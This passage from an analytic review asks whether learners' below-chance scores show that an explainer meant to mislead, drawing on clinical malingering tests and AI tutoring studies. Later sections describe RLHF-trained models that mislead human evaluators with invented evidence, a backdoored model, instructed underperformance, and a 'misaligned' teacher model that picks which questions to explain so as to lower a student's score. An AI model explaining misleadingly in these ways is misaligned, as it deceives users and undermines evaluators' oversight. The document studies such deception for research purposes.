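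The High Court had to decide whether the defendant could stand trial, not whether every symptom was false, and it found that he had no mental impairment that would prevent him from doing so. Nuth and colleagues recommend the 2020 criteria for such cases and suggest reserving tailor-made tests for specific circumstances, such as unsophisticated feigning.

### When the inference is strong

Four features of clinical testing make a below-chance score good evidence of deliberate avoidance:

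- One person both has the information and chooses the answers. If Malik's answers depended on knowledge of his life, it was his own knowledge, and nobody else's mistake came between what he knew and what he chose, as a learner's mistake can when someone else does the explaining.
- The examiner knows the chance rate before the test begins, as long as the wrong answers are no more attractive than the right ones to someone who is guessing.
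- There are many separate items, and no single misunderstanding can cause errors on all of them. Ten questions that all invite the same mistake about coins may be little better than one.
- The examinee has no earlier false belief about the material. Nobody arrives with a mistaken opinion about a five-digit number that the examiner showed five seconds ago. On a general knowledge test made up of popular misconceptions, by contrast, an honest person could easily score below chance by answering every question as well as he can.

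## Carrying the argument over from test-taker to explainer

In the clinic, the person under suspicion takes the test. When the suspect is an explainer, a learner takes it, and an investigator has to reason from the learner's answers back to what the explainer knew and wanted. Each of the six steps in the clinical argument then needs a new version:

1. An explainer who doesn't know the answers can't lower the learner's score.
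2. The investigator knows what the learner would have scored without the explanation.
3. A score far below that requires information about the right answers, and the explainer is the one who had it.
4. The explainer used this information to decide what to say, and the learner followed.
5. The explainer did so deliberately.
6. The aim was to mislead.

The fourth step is harder for an explainer than for an examinee in the clinic. An examinee who wants to miss a question only has to recognise the right answer and choose another. An explainer has to get a learner to choose a wrong answer, and when there are several, it helps to know which one the learner will accept. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which tests how well language models predict students' answers, treats this as a separate skill from knowing the subject. It cites research in which students learned more from teachers who could predict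 their most common mistakes. The same skill would therefore also help a teacher who wanted to mislead.

No one seems to have published research that infers an explainer's intent from learners' below-chance scores, though some work comes close. Cacioli applies the clinical argument to AI models' own answers, but treats a below-chance score as compatible with deliberate avoidance rather than proof of it. A model might also score below chance because of how it follows instructions or responds to the layout of the options.

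Other researchers have measured learners' scores, but they knew the explainer's intent because they had set it themselves. Saha and colleagues built a "misaligned" teacher model that could lower its student's performance to chance. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people judged news headlines 14 percentage points less accurately after reading deceptive explanations than with no feedback. *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) compares a model's answers with and without a deceptive explanation, and labels the model "deceived" if a right answer becomes wrong. That label is reasonable because the researchers had asked for explanations supporting wrong answers. A sincere but mistaken explanation could change the same answers, so an investigator who doesn't know the intent can't use the label.

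For now, the argument has to be judged by reasoning. It can fail in at least four ways: confusion, reversal, a single wrong rule, or a sincere false belief. The examples are mostly made up, so they show that a step can fail but not how often it does in practice.

### Confusion

Suppose an explanation muddles a learner so badly that she guesses on a share s of the items and answers the rest as before. If her accuracy was a, and each item has k options, it becomes

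(1 − s)a + s/k

With a = 0.70, k = 2 and s = 0.5, this is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. She loses 10 points, even if the explainer knew nothing about the answers and only wanted to help. The first step fails because an ignorant explainer can still stop a learner from using what she already knows.

The explanation needs to do less damage than "half the items" suggests. A learner who scores 70 out of 100 might know 40 of the answers and guess the other 60, getting 30 of them right. Making her guess on those 60 changes nothing. To lower her score by 10 points, the explanation only has to make her guess on 20 items she knew, since she will still get about 10 of those right by luck.

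The loss is s(a − 1/k), so it grows with the number of options. On four-option items, the same amount of confusion would lower her score from 70 to 47.5 per cent, more than twice the loss on two-option items. A large fall is therefore not in itself a sign of intent.

However, confusion that affects all the items evenly can only move accuracy towards chance, 1/k, and never past it. On two-option items, where guessing gives an expected score of 50%, such confusion could explain a large group's fall from 60% to 52%, but a fall to 45% must have another cause. A score below the unassisted baseline is therefore much like a failed empirical cut-off in the clinic, which is a sign of a problem but not of deliberate avoidance.

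The same explanations may also harm one learner and help another. In *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2023), explanations by GPT-3.5 lowered the accuracy of one small model from 28.4 to 18.1 per cent but raised that of four others. The teacher's intentions are therefore unlikely to explain the loss.

### Reversal

Imagine a learner who has practised telling apart two made-up species of beetle, glims and tovs, and names 70 of 100 photographs correctly. An explainer then tells her, wrongly, that somebody had swapped the names on her practice cards. She sorts the beetles as before but swaps the two names. Every right answer becomes wrong and vice versa, so her score falls from 70 to 30. Somebody guessing at random would score 30 or lower only about 4 times in 100,000.

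The learner's score shows that she had information about the beetles, but the explainer may never have seen a beetle and may only have repeated a rumour about the cards. The third step fails because it attributes the learner's knowledge to the explainer, a mistake that can't arise in the clinic.

With more categories, her score can fall even further. If there were four species and she shuffled their names so that none kept its own, all 70 right answers would become wrong. If her 30 mistakes had been spread evenly over the three wrong names, 10 of them would become right, so she would score 10, when guessing would give her 25.

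Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, produced reversals like this with labelled examples instead of explanations. They showed language models 16 examples of each category, such as positive and negative reviews, with every label flipped. They then scored the models' classifications of new texts against the normal labels. Over six tasks, the average accuracy of the model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, compared with the 9.7 per cent that a perfect reversal would have produced.

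Smaller models' scores fell only a little, and no model in the GPT-3 family scored significantly below guessing. An investigator who saw only the scores might conclude that the examples had confused the weak models and misled the strong ones. But both had received the same kind of examples, and they differed in how well they followed them. The researchers flipped the labels on purpose, but the models would presumably have done just as badly if someone had flipped them by accident.

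Sometimes a learner's own habits are enough to push its score below chance. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), the researchers flipped the labels in both the examples and the answer key, so a model only had to follow the examples to do well. Instruction-tuned models, which had extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, still scored far below chance because they kept to the usual meanings of the labels. The examples didn't mislead them, since they were correct according to the key, and the models would presumably have scored below chance without any examples at all.

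### One rule behind many items

Suppose a test shows 100 pairs of beetles and asks which beetle in each pair is older. The older one always has more spots. Learners who don't know this will guess and get about 50 right. An explainer who only vaguely remembers that spots matter tells them the older beetle has fewer. Learners who always follow this rule will score 0.

The explainer guessed once, about the direction of a single rule, and had a 1/2 chance of getting it wrong. If a learner had instead guessed on each of the 100 items, the probability of getting them all wrong would have been about 1 in 10^30.

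This also limits how much suspicion the result justifies. Even if an explainer who knew the rule and deliberately reversed it produced a score of 0 every time, that score would be only twice as likely from this explainer as from one who guessed. An investigator who had considered the two equally likely should now put the odds at two to one in favor of deliberate reversal, which supports the modest version of the claim but not the strong one.

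The relevant count is therefore the number of independent explanations, not the number of items. In the table, an ignorant explainer guesses the direction of each rule, and the learner follows every rule exactly. The test always has 100 items, divided equally among the rules.

| Independent rules | Items per rule | Probability that the learner scores 30 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 |
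| 2 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00004 |

A score of 30 is very strong evidence against ignorance if the learner received 100 separate explanations, but weak evidence if the learner received only 10. With 20 rules, an explainer who guesses has a probability of about 0.02 of getting 5 or fewer right, so a learner would have to score 25 or lower for the probability to fall below the conventional 0.05 limit.

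Real tests can have very few units. In the board-game experiment by Ai and colleagues, the final test had 15 positions, but the machine-learned theory had only three main rules, one each for winning in one, two or three moves. Each rule applied to five positions, and the three-move rule relied on the two-move rule. Treating a low score on this test as 15 independent failures would greatly overstate the evidence about the explainer.

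Adding learners doesn't solve this problem. A thousand people who read the same wrong rule about spots will make the same 100 mistakes. Their scores would show that the explanation reliably does harm, but would give no further evidence of what the explainer knew. Mistakes tend to cluster even without such an obvious rule. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) compared several ways of explaining a question-answering system's answers to its users. In each version, most of the users' errors fell on about 50 questions, and about 40 of these were the same across versions.

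Twenty rules may not be 20 separate guesses either. An explainer might assume that beetles gain more of everything as they age, and so tell learners that older ones have more spots, longer horns and thicker shells. If the opposite is true, that one assumption has produced 20 wrong rules.

### Sincere false belief

An explainer can also hold many separate beliefs and be wrong about most of them. This is likely on trick questions, where the test-writer has looked for topics on which the popular answer is false. Suppose an explainer who shares the popular beliefs would get only 20 of 100 such questions right. Its learners have never thought about the topics and would score 50 by guessing. If they adopt the explainer's answer on a share f of the questions and otherwise answer as before, their accuracy becomes

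f × e + (1 − f) × a

where e is the *explainer's own score*, the share of the learner's test items that the explainer gets right when it answers them itself. With e = 0.20, a = 0.50 and f = 0.5, the result is 0.35. A guesser would score 35 or lower on 100 questions about 2 times in 1,000, so this is well below chance. Counting explanations instead of items is no help here, because the explainer may have given an honest and separate explanation for every question.

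The missing information came from the test-writer, who knew the right answers and chose questions that people tend to get wrong. As a result, the explainer's beliefs were wrong far more often than expected by chance, even though the explainer neither knew the truth nor tried to avoid it.

Learners who already share the popular beliefs might start with a score of 30. A thoroughly confusing explanation would help them by replacing some of their firm mistakes with guesses and bringing the score closer to 50.

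Ordinary questions can also produce sincere errors of this kind. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, one passage contained the correct answer, 15 teams, but a phrase about 30 teams playing in the National League misled many users. Between 30 and 35 per cent of errors came from similar overlaps in wording between the question and the evidence, and the model made the same mistakes as its users. A learner who is prone to the same error as the explainer will find it hard to notice.

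An explainer can't be wrong about the answers when the test is to predict the explainer's own decisions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) uses this kind of test and treats an explanation as a channel of communication between a teacher and a student. In its example, a student studies a committee's past admissions decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicts what the committee will decide about new applicants. The committee's decisions are the correct answers, but the committee could be sincerely wrong about its reasons. If it believes it ignores which school applicants went to but in fact favours some schools, its honest explanation could lead the student to wrong predictions.

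### What survives

Part of the inference still holds if the test is designed for it. Imagine a machine with 20 levers, each of which either heats or cools a room. The builder tossed a coin for each lever to decide which. Learners who have never seen the machine can only guess, and get about 10 levers right. An explainer who has had access to the machine then explains each lever separately. Afterwards, the learners all give the same answer for every lever and get only 3 right. The probability of getting 3 or fewer right by guessing is about 1 in 800.

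If the explainer had known nothing about the coin tosses, the learners' answers would have matched the coin half the time, whatever the explainer said about the levers. This would hold even if the learners were confused, gullible or determined to do the opposite of what they were told. They had no knowledge of their own to reverse, and no popular belief about the levers could have misled the explainer. A score of 3 is therefore good evidence that the explanations carried information about the answers.

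This conclusion depends on the learners guessing on every item without help, which the investigator has to check. An average of 50 per cent doesn't establish this, because learners might know half the answers on a 100-item test and be confidently wrong about the rest. An explanation that made them guess on the 50 items they knew, and left their wrong answers unchanged, would lower their score to about 25. Confusion would take these learners below chance because it would affect only the items they knew.

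Clinicians face a similar problem when they write questions about one person's life or alleged crime. *Symptom validity testing of feigned amnesia for a mock crime* dealt with it by pairing each correct answer with an equally plausible alternative.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses a neater method. Its questions are about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. The researchers shuffled the correct end points among the questions, so each wrong answer was the right answer to another question. Wrong answers therefore looked just like right ones, and a control given only the proposed answer scored exactly 0.500.

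The investigator also has to randomise the answer key in two ways. The first is to shuffle the positions of the options. When Cacioli told one model to underperform on ten-option questions, it drifted towards options E and F wherever the right answer was. On a test where those options were rarely right, this habit could look like avoidance of the right answer. The second is to randomise what is true, as the builder did with the levers, because shuffling the options on a set of trick questions would leave the false beliefs in place.

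A key with equal numbers of each answer may not be random. Suppose the answer is "yes" for exactly 50 items on a test and "no" for the other 50. An explainer truthfully gives the learner 99 of the answers, and she bets that the last one will match the majority. If the last answer is "yes", she has seen 49 yeses and 50 noes, so she says "no" and is wrong. If they repeat this for each item in turn, she will score 0 out of 100. If she had known that the key was balanced, the same information would have given her a perfect score.

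*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this problem in brain research. A program had to learn to tell two experimental conditions apart. Only the order of the conditions affected the measurements, not the conditions themselves, and the researcher had balanced that order over four runs. The program predicted each run after training on the other three. Two of those three always had the opposite order to the run it was predicting, so it learned the wrong association each time and scored 0 per cent.

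Choosing the order of each run by coin toss brought the average back to 50 per cent. But with only four runs, the program still scored 0 in three of the eight possible designs. Görgen and colleagues also note that the ordinary binomial test produces too many "significant" below-chance results when the same data are used for both training and testing. An investigator can avoid this by testing learners on separate items whose answers were not used to teach other items.

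Patterns in the facts can cause the same trouble. Suppose a lamp has two switches and lights up when exactly one of them is on. An explainer truthfully reports that the lamp is dark when both switches are off, and lit when only the left or only the right one is on. Most people would then wrongly expect it to be lit with both on. *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) calls this "anti-learning" and claims that any machine-learning method shown three of four such cases will get the fourth wrong. That claim is too strong, since a learner that considered the "exactly one" rule would get it right. But in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020), a standard method scored 0 per cent on three artificial datasets when it had to predict each case from all the others. Independent coin tosses remove such patterns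 from the facts, as long as there are enough tosses.

A test that meets all these conditions is very different from ordinary teaching. Learners usually know something about the subject, and the correct answer to a question such as whether a whale is a fish can't be chosen at random. The repaired inference suits tests built to examine an explainer, but it doesn't apply directly to a class of students who did worse than expected.

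### Information without the purpose to mislead

Even the result with the levers doesn't show that the explainer wanted the learners to fail. It might have read the settings from a panel with the heating and cooling signs swapped. Its explanations would then carry information about nearly every lever, although it sincerely believed the opposite of the truth about most of them.

Alternatively, the explainer might have known the answers and described the levers correctly. If somebody had warned the learners that it was a liar, they might have done the opposite of what it said. The explanations would again have contained the information, but the learners would have reversed it.

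An explainer can even know the right answers and give wrong ones to help. Suppose it has heard that "heat" and "cool" are swapped on the learners' answer sheets, so it reverses its advice to get them to tick the correct boxes. If the rumour is false, the learners will score far below chance, just as they would if the explainer had meant to deceive them.

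## How honest explanations lower performance

Well-meant explanations have also left real learners worse off, for reasons unrelated to swapped labels or false rumours. The causes produce different patterns in the scores, which can help an investigator who doesn't know the explainer's intent.

### Rules too long to take in

Ai and colleagues tested true explanations, some of which apparently did harm. The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the "Island Game" so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory carries one or more resource symbols. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the nine squares of noughts and crosses.

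A program called MIPlain produced rules for winning based on counting "pairs", lines in which a player holds two places and the third is empty. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that leaves her with two pairs and her opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. To win in three, she makes a move that leaves her with exactly one pair, after checking that she can win in two once the opponent blocks it. The researchers turned these rules into text and pictures, which also showed where the wrong move would lead.

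Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The main analysis covers the 58 with middling scores on the first test, split at random into 29 who received explanations and 29 who did not. The explanations made no clear difference for one-move wins, helped with two-move wins (p = 0.028), and lowered performance on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

These two p-values are for different comparisons. The first is for the difference between the two groups after training, as the definition of explanatory effect requires. The second, as Ai and colleagues word it, is for a drop from before to after training within the group that received explanations. They say both groups started at the same level on these positions and conclude that the explanations did worse than learning alone, but they give no separate p-value for that comparison.

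The result has had little confirmation. Among the students analysed in one sample, seven with explanations and two without, the fall in performance was not statistically significant. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, found no consistent benefit or harm. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve and that the children had too much to take in.

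They explain the pattern in the Island Game with a "cognitive window", a pair of limits that a useful explanation has to respect. The first limit is on how much there is to learn. They picture a learner as searching through all the rules that somebody could build from the available parts. With p basic concepts, m templates for combining them and at most j conditions in each clause, the number of possible rule sets with n clauses is

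m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

In this game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Judging by what people wrote about their strategies, the researchers put the limit at two clauses for the online workers and four for the students, or about 1,000 and 1 million. The three-move rule has seven clauses written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. They predict harm above the limit because people take away only part of the rule. A player who remembers "make one pair" but forgets the rest may see several moves that fit and be unable to tell which one wins.

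The second limit is on the effort of using the rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this by counting the symbols a person would have to handle. A board with nine places counts as 10, and finding one legal move counts as 34. If using the rule takes as much effort as working out the answer from the basic rules of the game, they predict no benefit. The one-move rule is just to make the winning move, which saves no effort. The two-move and three-move rules save effort by replacing some of the looking ahead with counting, but the three-move rule is too long to learn.

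The window fits the results, but three rules are very few to test it on, and only one exceeds the first limit. The researchers also set that limit using answers that people wrote in the same experiment. The three-move rule may have done harm for another reason, such as requiring learners to imagine the opponent's reply.

If length was the problem, teaching the parts separately should help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly combining smaller ordered lists. People with no programming background did better when they learned to merge two ordered lists before learning to sort than in the opposite order. Explanations during the merging lesson also improved their later sorting.

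The order of practice questions can affect learning even when the explainer stays the same. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Bastani and Chung describe a trial in which every student had the same AI tutor but some got a personalised sequence of questions. Those students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. An explainer could therefore lower scores by choosing a poor sequence, without saying anything false.

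### Practice that the tool did instead

Explanations can also take the place of practice. In the school trial with GPT-4, students who had practised with the ordinary version did worse once they lost access to it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper behind Bastani and colleagues' 2025 article, describes the trial, which ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Each class practised with the ordinary chatbot, the hint-giving version or no AI, and the rest of the session was the same for all classes.

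On the exam, students who had practised without AI averaged 32.1 points out of 100. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 5.4 points (17 per cent) lower, and those who had used the hint-giving version scored 0.4 points lower. The 5.4-point estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the true loss could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 points.

The chatbot might have taught students wrong methods, or it might have done work that they needed to do themselves. Comparing it with the hint-giving version doesn't show which, because the researchers had both given that version the correct solutions and told it not to reveal them. So they looked at individual problems. When they asked the ordinary chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were in reasoning rather than arithmetic.

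The researchers' estimates imply that students practicing with the chatbot scored 36 points higher than those practicing without it on problems that it always got right, but about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Nobody had tried to mislead the students, who had apparently followed the chatbot's incorrect reasoning.

The loss on the exam depended much less on the chatbot's errors. Faulty reasoning on the matching practice problem added an estimated 2.9 points to the loss (standard error 4.0), so the true effect could easily be zero. There was weak evidence that arithmetic errors carried over. If false methods had caused most of the damage, students should have done much worse on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot had got wrong. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch", and the students' most common message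 was "What is the answer?"

Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, so an investigator who relied on their complaints would have missed the loss.

### Trials in which AI help worked

Unrestricted access does not always have this effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use ordinary ChatGPT or any other generative AI, and the rest could not. All then took a test without help. Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they still scored 3.9 points higher on a new test, and their unaided essays were also better.

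How students used the tool may explain much of the contrast with the Turkish school. In this experiment, 56 per cent of those with access asked the AI to explain concepts, and 29 per cent had it draft text. Those who used it like a tutor kept their gains, while those who had it write for them did not. The evidence on the second group is very weak, however, because it included only 9 per cent of AI users, about ten people at most, and they had chosen how to use the tool. The tasks also differed. Reading an explanation may be enough to learn a fact about gene editing, but learning to solve new mathematics problems usually takes practice.

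A much larger trial tested AI tools that teachers had designed for their own courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in science, technology and mathematics courses over three semesters. They randomly assigned classes to get their teacher's tools immediately or a term later. On exams taken without AI, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had worked on the Turkish trial, were co-authors.

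Li and colleagues say their findings contradict the earlier negative ones, but the two trials tested different things. Most of the university teachers made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer, much like the hint-giving version in Turkey. The comparison groups may also differ, since students in the delayed classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home in 2025 and 2026. The trial may therefore have measured the benefit of a well-designed tool over a generic one. It also covered 33 kinds of AI use and was too small to show which helped.

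In a smaller experiment, reported in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two hint groups' learning gains did not differ significantly.

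These results weaken the idea that AI help usually leaves people worse off. But they don't show that honest help harms learners rarely enough to support the strong version of the claim, since a chatbot meant to help caused such harm in a large randomised trial. The results also suggest that an investigator should find out how learners used the help before asking what the explainer wanted.

Teachers face an "assistance dilemma" because too much help can stop students from thinking, but withholding help to prevent dependence can leave them stuck. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, analysed 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor whose instructions forbade it to solve the problem. The odds that a student would recover on the next turn fell by 12.7 per cent with each further turn they stayed stuck. After one of the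 tutor's scripted questions had failed, students answered correctly next time in 28.1 per cent of cases when the tutor repeated the question, and in 39.8 per cent when it addressed the mistake instead.

Students who stay stuck may differ in other ways from those who recover, so the figures don't prove that repeated questions caused the harm. But the tutor was withholding for the students' benefit, so withholding is not always a sign of bad intentions.

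### A teacher who pictures the task differently

An explainer who knows every answer and means well may still teach badly because the learner organises the material differently. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, using a task that let them control both what the teacher knows and how the teacher pictures the material.

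The material is a grid of items, such as stick-figure dinosaurs, that belong to several categories. The teacher sees a label for every item and reveals one example from each category. The student then has to label the rest. A sensible strategy is to give each item the label of the nearest example, which works well if teacher and student have the same grid. But if the student's grid is arranged differently, an example from the middle of a category on the teacher's grid may sit among items from another category on the student's. The student will then mislabel those items, even though the teacher's example was correct.

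In the experiment, computer programs taught 480 people. Students did about as well with a teacher that made no errors, but whose grid had a similarity of only 0.3 to theirs, as with a teacher that had a similarity of 0.8 but got 40 per cent of its labels wrong. With a somewhat lower error rate, the second teacher would presumably have been better. The researchers varied the error rates afterwards, in the analysis, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

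Participants also brought their own assumptions. When the categories ran in columns, several ignored the nearest examples and labelled the grid in other regular patterns. A teacher who expected them to copy the nearest label would have chosen unhelpful examples, even with an identical grid.

The experiment compares teachers only with one another, not with the absence of a teacher. An untaught student could only guess the labels, so a poor match would often do no worse than leave the student near chance. It could do more damage if each example happened to land among items from one particular wrong category. Even though everything the teacher said was true, the student would then mislabel nearly everything.

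A similar mismatch may arise between AI systems and people. Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that systems that outperform people on a task often represent it differently from how people do. Showing that an explainer knew the answers therefore doesn't prove that it deliberately steered the learner away from them.

### Help that suits someone else, and rules that hide exceptions

The same explanation can also help a beginner and hinder an expert. Educational psychologists, notably Kalyuga and colleagues, call this the expertise reversal effect. A beginner needs each step spelled out, while someone who already has a working method must spend effort ignoring the steps or reconciling them with that method.

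Evidence of this from AI tutoring is thin. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, mentions expertise reversal as one possible reason why generative AI seemed slightly more useful for solving problems than for acquiring knowledge. But the difference was not statistically significant, and comparing tasks at best tests for differences between learners only indirectly.

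Explaining can also do harm when the material has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) found that trying to explain what they are learning can make people overgeneralise. Explaining encourages them to look for one pattern behind all the cases, and once they think they have found it, they may stop paying attention to the cases that don't fit.

Suppose a learner is studying 20 mushrooms, half of them poisonous. In 16 of the 20, red caps are poisonous and brown caps are safe, but in the other four the reverse is true. If she memorises the mushrooms individually, she might get 18 right. If somebody tells her the rule about caps and she trusts it completely, she will get 16. That is still well above chance, but it is two fewer than she might have got without the rule, even though the rule is mostly true.

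If the test contained only the four exceptions, she would score 0, whereas memorising might have given her three or four. Her score would be the same whether the teacher mentioned the rule in good faith or knew what was on the test. The investigator therefore needs to know who chose the items and whether the teacher knew them in advance.

### Explanations that win approval

Some explanations do harm because they are convincing. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators screened entries to a competition for projects with a social benefit. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written reasons. The researchers compared their decisions with those of an expert panel.

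The AI's recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions. When the AI also gave reasons, evaluators followed it more often, but their decisions did not improve, and they accepted more of its mistaken advice to reject good projects. The researchers think evaluators relied on the persuasive text instead of checking the advice. The explanations apparently cancelled the benefit of the bare recommendations, but did not necessarily leave people worse off than if they had worked alone.

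Training can make this problem worse. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss a mistake, the training rewards it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained this way become better at the task or just better at persuading people.

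In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to be careful. The researchers tried two sets of ratings, one from people who had judged arguments about such questions and one based on users' general preferences between chatbots.

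In a second task, computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Here the researchers replaced human ratings with an automatic reward for passing two simple tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs in much the same way.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after training (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
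|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the models' answers barely became more accurate, but people approved of them more often and made more mistakes in judging them. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training on ratings of arguments, the share of evaluators who accepted the wrong answer rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The evaluators' comments suggest that on the reading task the trained models picked out or invented supporting evidence and made consistent but untrue arguments. On the programming task, the models seem to have written code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

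With an error rate of 58.5 per cent, evaluators were right only 41.5 per cent of the time on questions with two options. Someone guessing on 250 such questions would do that badly about 5 times in 1,000. A clinician who saw this score from a patient on a memory test would suspect the patient of deliberately avoiding the correct answers. The evaluators here were paid to be right, yet they scored below chance when assisted by a model that nobody had trained to deceive them.

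The comparison with chance is approximate. The true chance rate may not be exactly half, because the researchers reweighted their results and counted an evaluator who was exactly 50 per cent confident as disagreeing with the model. The loss is also measured against how evaluators scored with arguments from the same model before RLHF, not against how they would have scored with no argument. The models had only about seven billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

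### Between honest failure and misdirection

When a model trained with RLHF gives a misleading explanation, it is hard to call the harm an honest failure. An argument that makes a wrong answer look right earns the same approval as a good argument for a right one, so the training can strengthen the features that mislead people. A teacher who confuses a class does so by accident, because her explanations haven't been rewarded for being confusing. Selection can produce deception without intent, as it did in harmless butterflies that look like poisonous ones because birds have tended to leave the lookalikes alone.

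When a model trained for approval argues for a wrong answer, it isn't clearly misdirecting the evaluator either. It would gain just as much by persuading her of the right answer. It may simply have picked the wrong option and then defended it with the same skills it would have used for the right one.

Invented evidence is the hardest part to reconcile with this innocent account. A person who made up a quotation to support an answer would know it was made up, even if she believed the answer. The results do not show whether anything similar is true of the model. Even if so, the false evidence might still serve to win approval for an answer, without any preference for a wrong one.

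Wen and colleagues call the behaviour unintended because they used ordinary training methods and did nothing to encourage deception. If a company saw such results for its own model and continued in the same way, it still might not want its users to be wrong, but it could no longer say that their mistakes were unforeseen.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared, but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading through RLHF. These models may have had no internal record that their answers were wrong, or they may have had one that differed from the record in the deliberately trained model.

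## What happens when an explainer sets out to mislead

Wen and colleagues found misleading explanations that nobody had asked for. Other researchers have produced them on purpose, by having a model argue for wrong answers or by programming it to give explanations when they would do the most harm. In these experiments, some learners did much worse than they would have done alone, others did slightly worse, and a few did better.

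### A teacher that chose the wrong questions to explain

In the study where one language model taught another, Saha and colleagues also tried to make the teacher harmful. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether a snowy owl could survive in the Sonoran Desert. The student was Flan-T5-Large, which has about 780 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. It got 58.5 per cent of the questions right when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The teacher was Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family.

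In the first experiment, the researchers left the teacher's explanations alone and changed only which questions it explained. The teacher saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without help. For each test question, it then estimated how confident the student would be in the right answer with the teacher's explanation (c_with) and with its own reasoning (c_alone). The difference is the expected utility of explaining:

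utility = c_with − c_alone

A helpful teacher starts with the questions where an explanation has the highest utility. The misleading teacher started with those where it had the lowest, which the student would probably get right alone and wrong with an explanation.

When the misleading teacher explained 20 per cent of the questions, the student scored 53.0 per cent. When it explained 60 per cent, the student scored 50.8, which is about chance and 7.7 points below its score without help. A helpful teacher that explained the same number of questions raised the student's score to 71.2. Both teachers wrote their explanations in the same way, so the 20-point gap came from which questions they chose to explain. When the misleading teacher had to explain every question and could not choose among them, the student scored 62.5 per cent, better than it did without help.

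The student's accuracy fell much more on the questions the teacher picked than it did overall. Explaining the first fifth of the questions lowered the total score by 5.5 points, although the student's answers to the other four-fifths stayed the same. Its accuracy on the explained questions must therefore have dropped by about 28 points.

The student might have fallen well below chance if the teacher had predicted its answers better. Saha and colleagues also tested a helpful teacher that could see the student's real confidence instead of estimating it, and the student then reached 81.5 per cent. The explanations must therefore have corrected the student on at least 23 per cent of the questions. But explaining every question raised the score by only 4.5 points, from 58.5 to 63.0, so the explanations must also have turned right answers into wrong ones on at least 18.5 per cent. A teacher that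 explained only the questions in this second group would have left the student at 40 per cent or lower, without writing anything intended to mislead.

### False explanations that still helped

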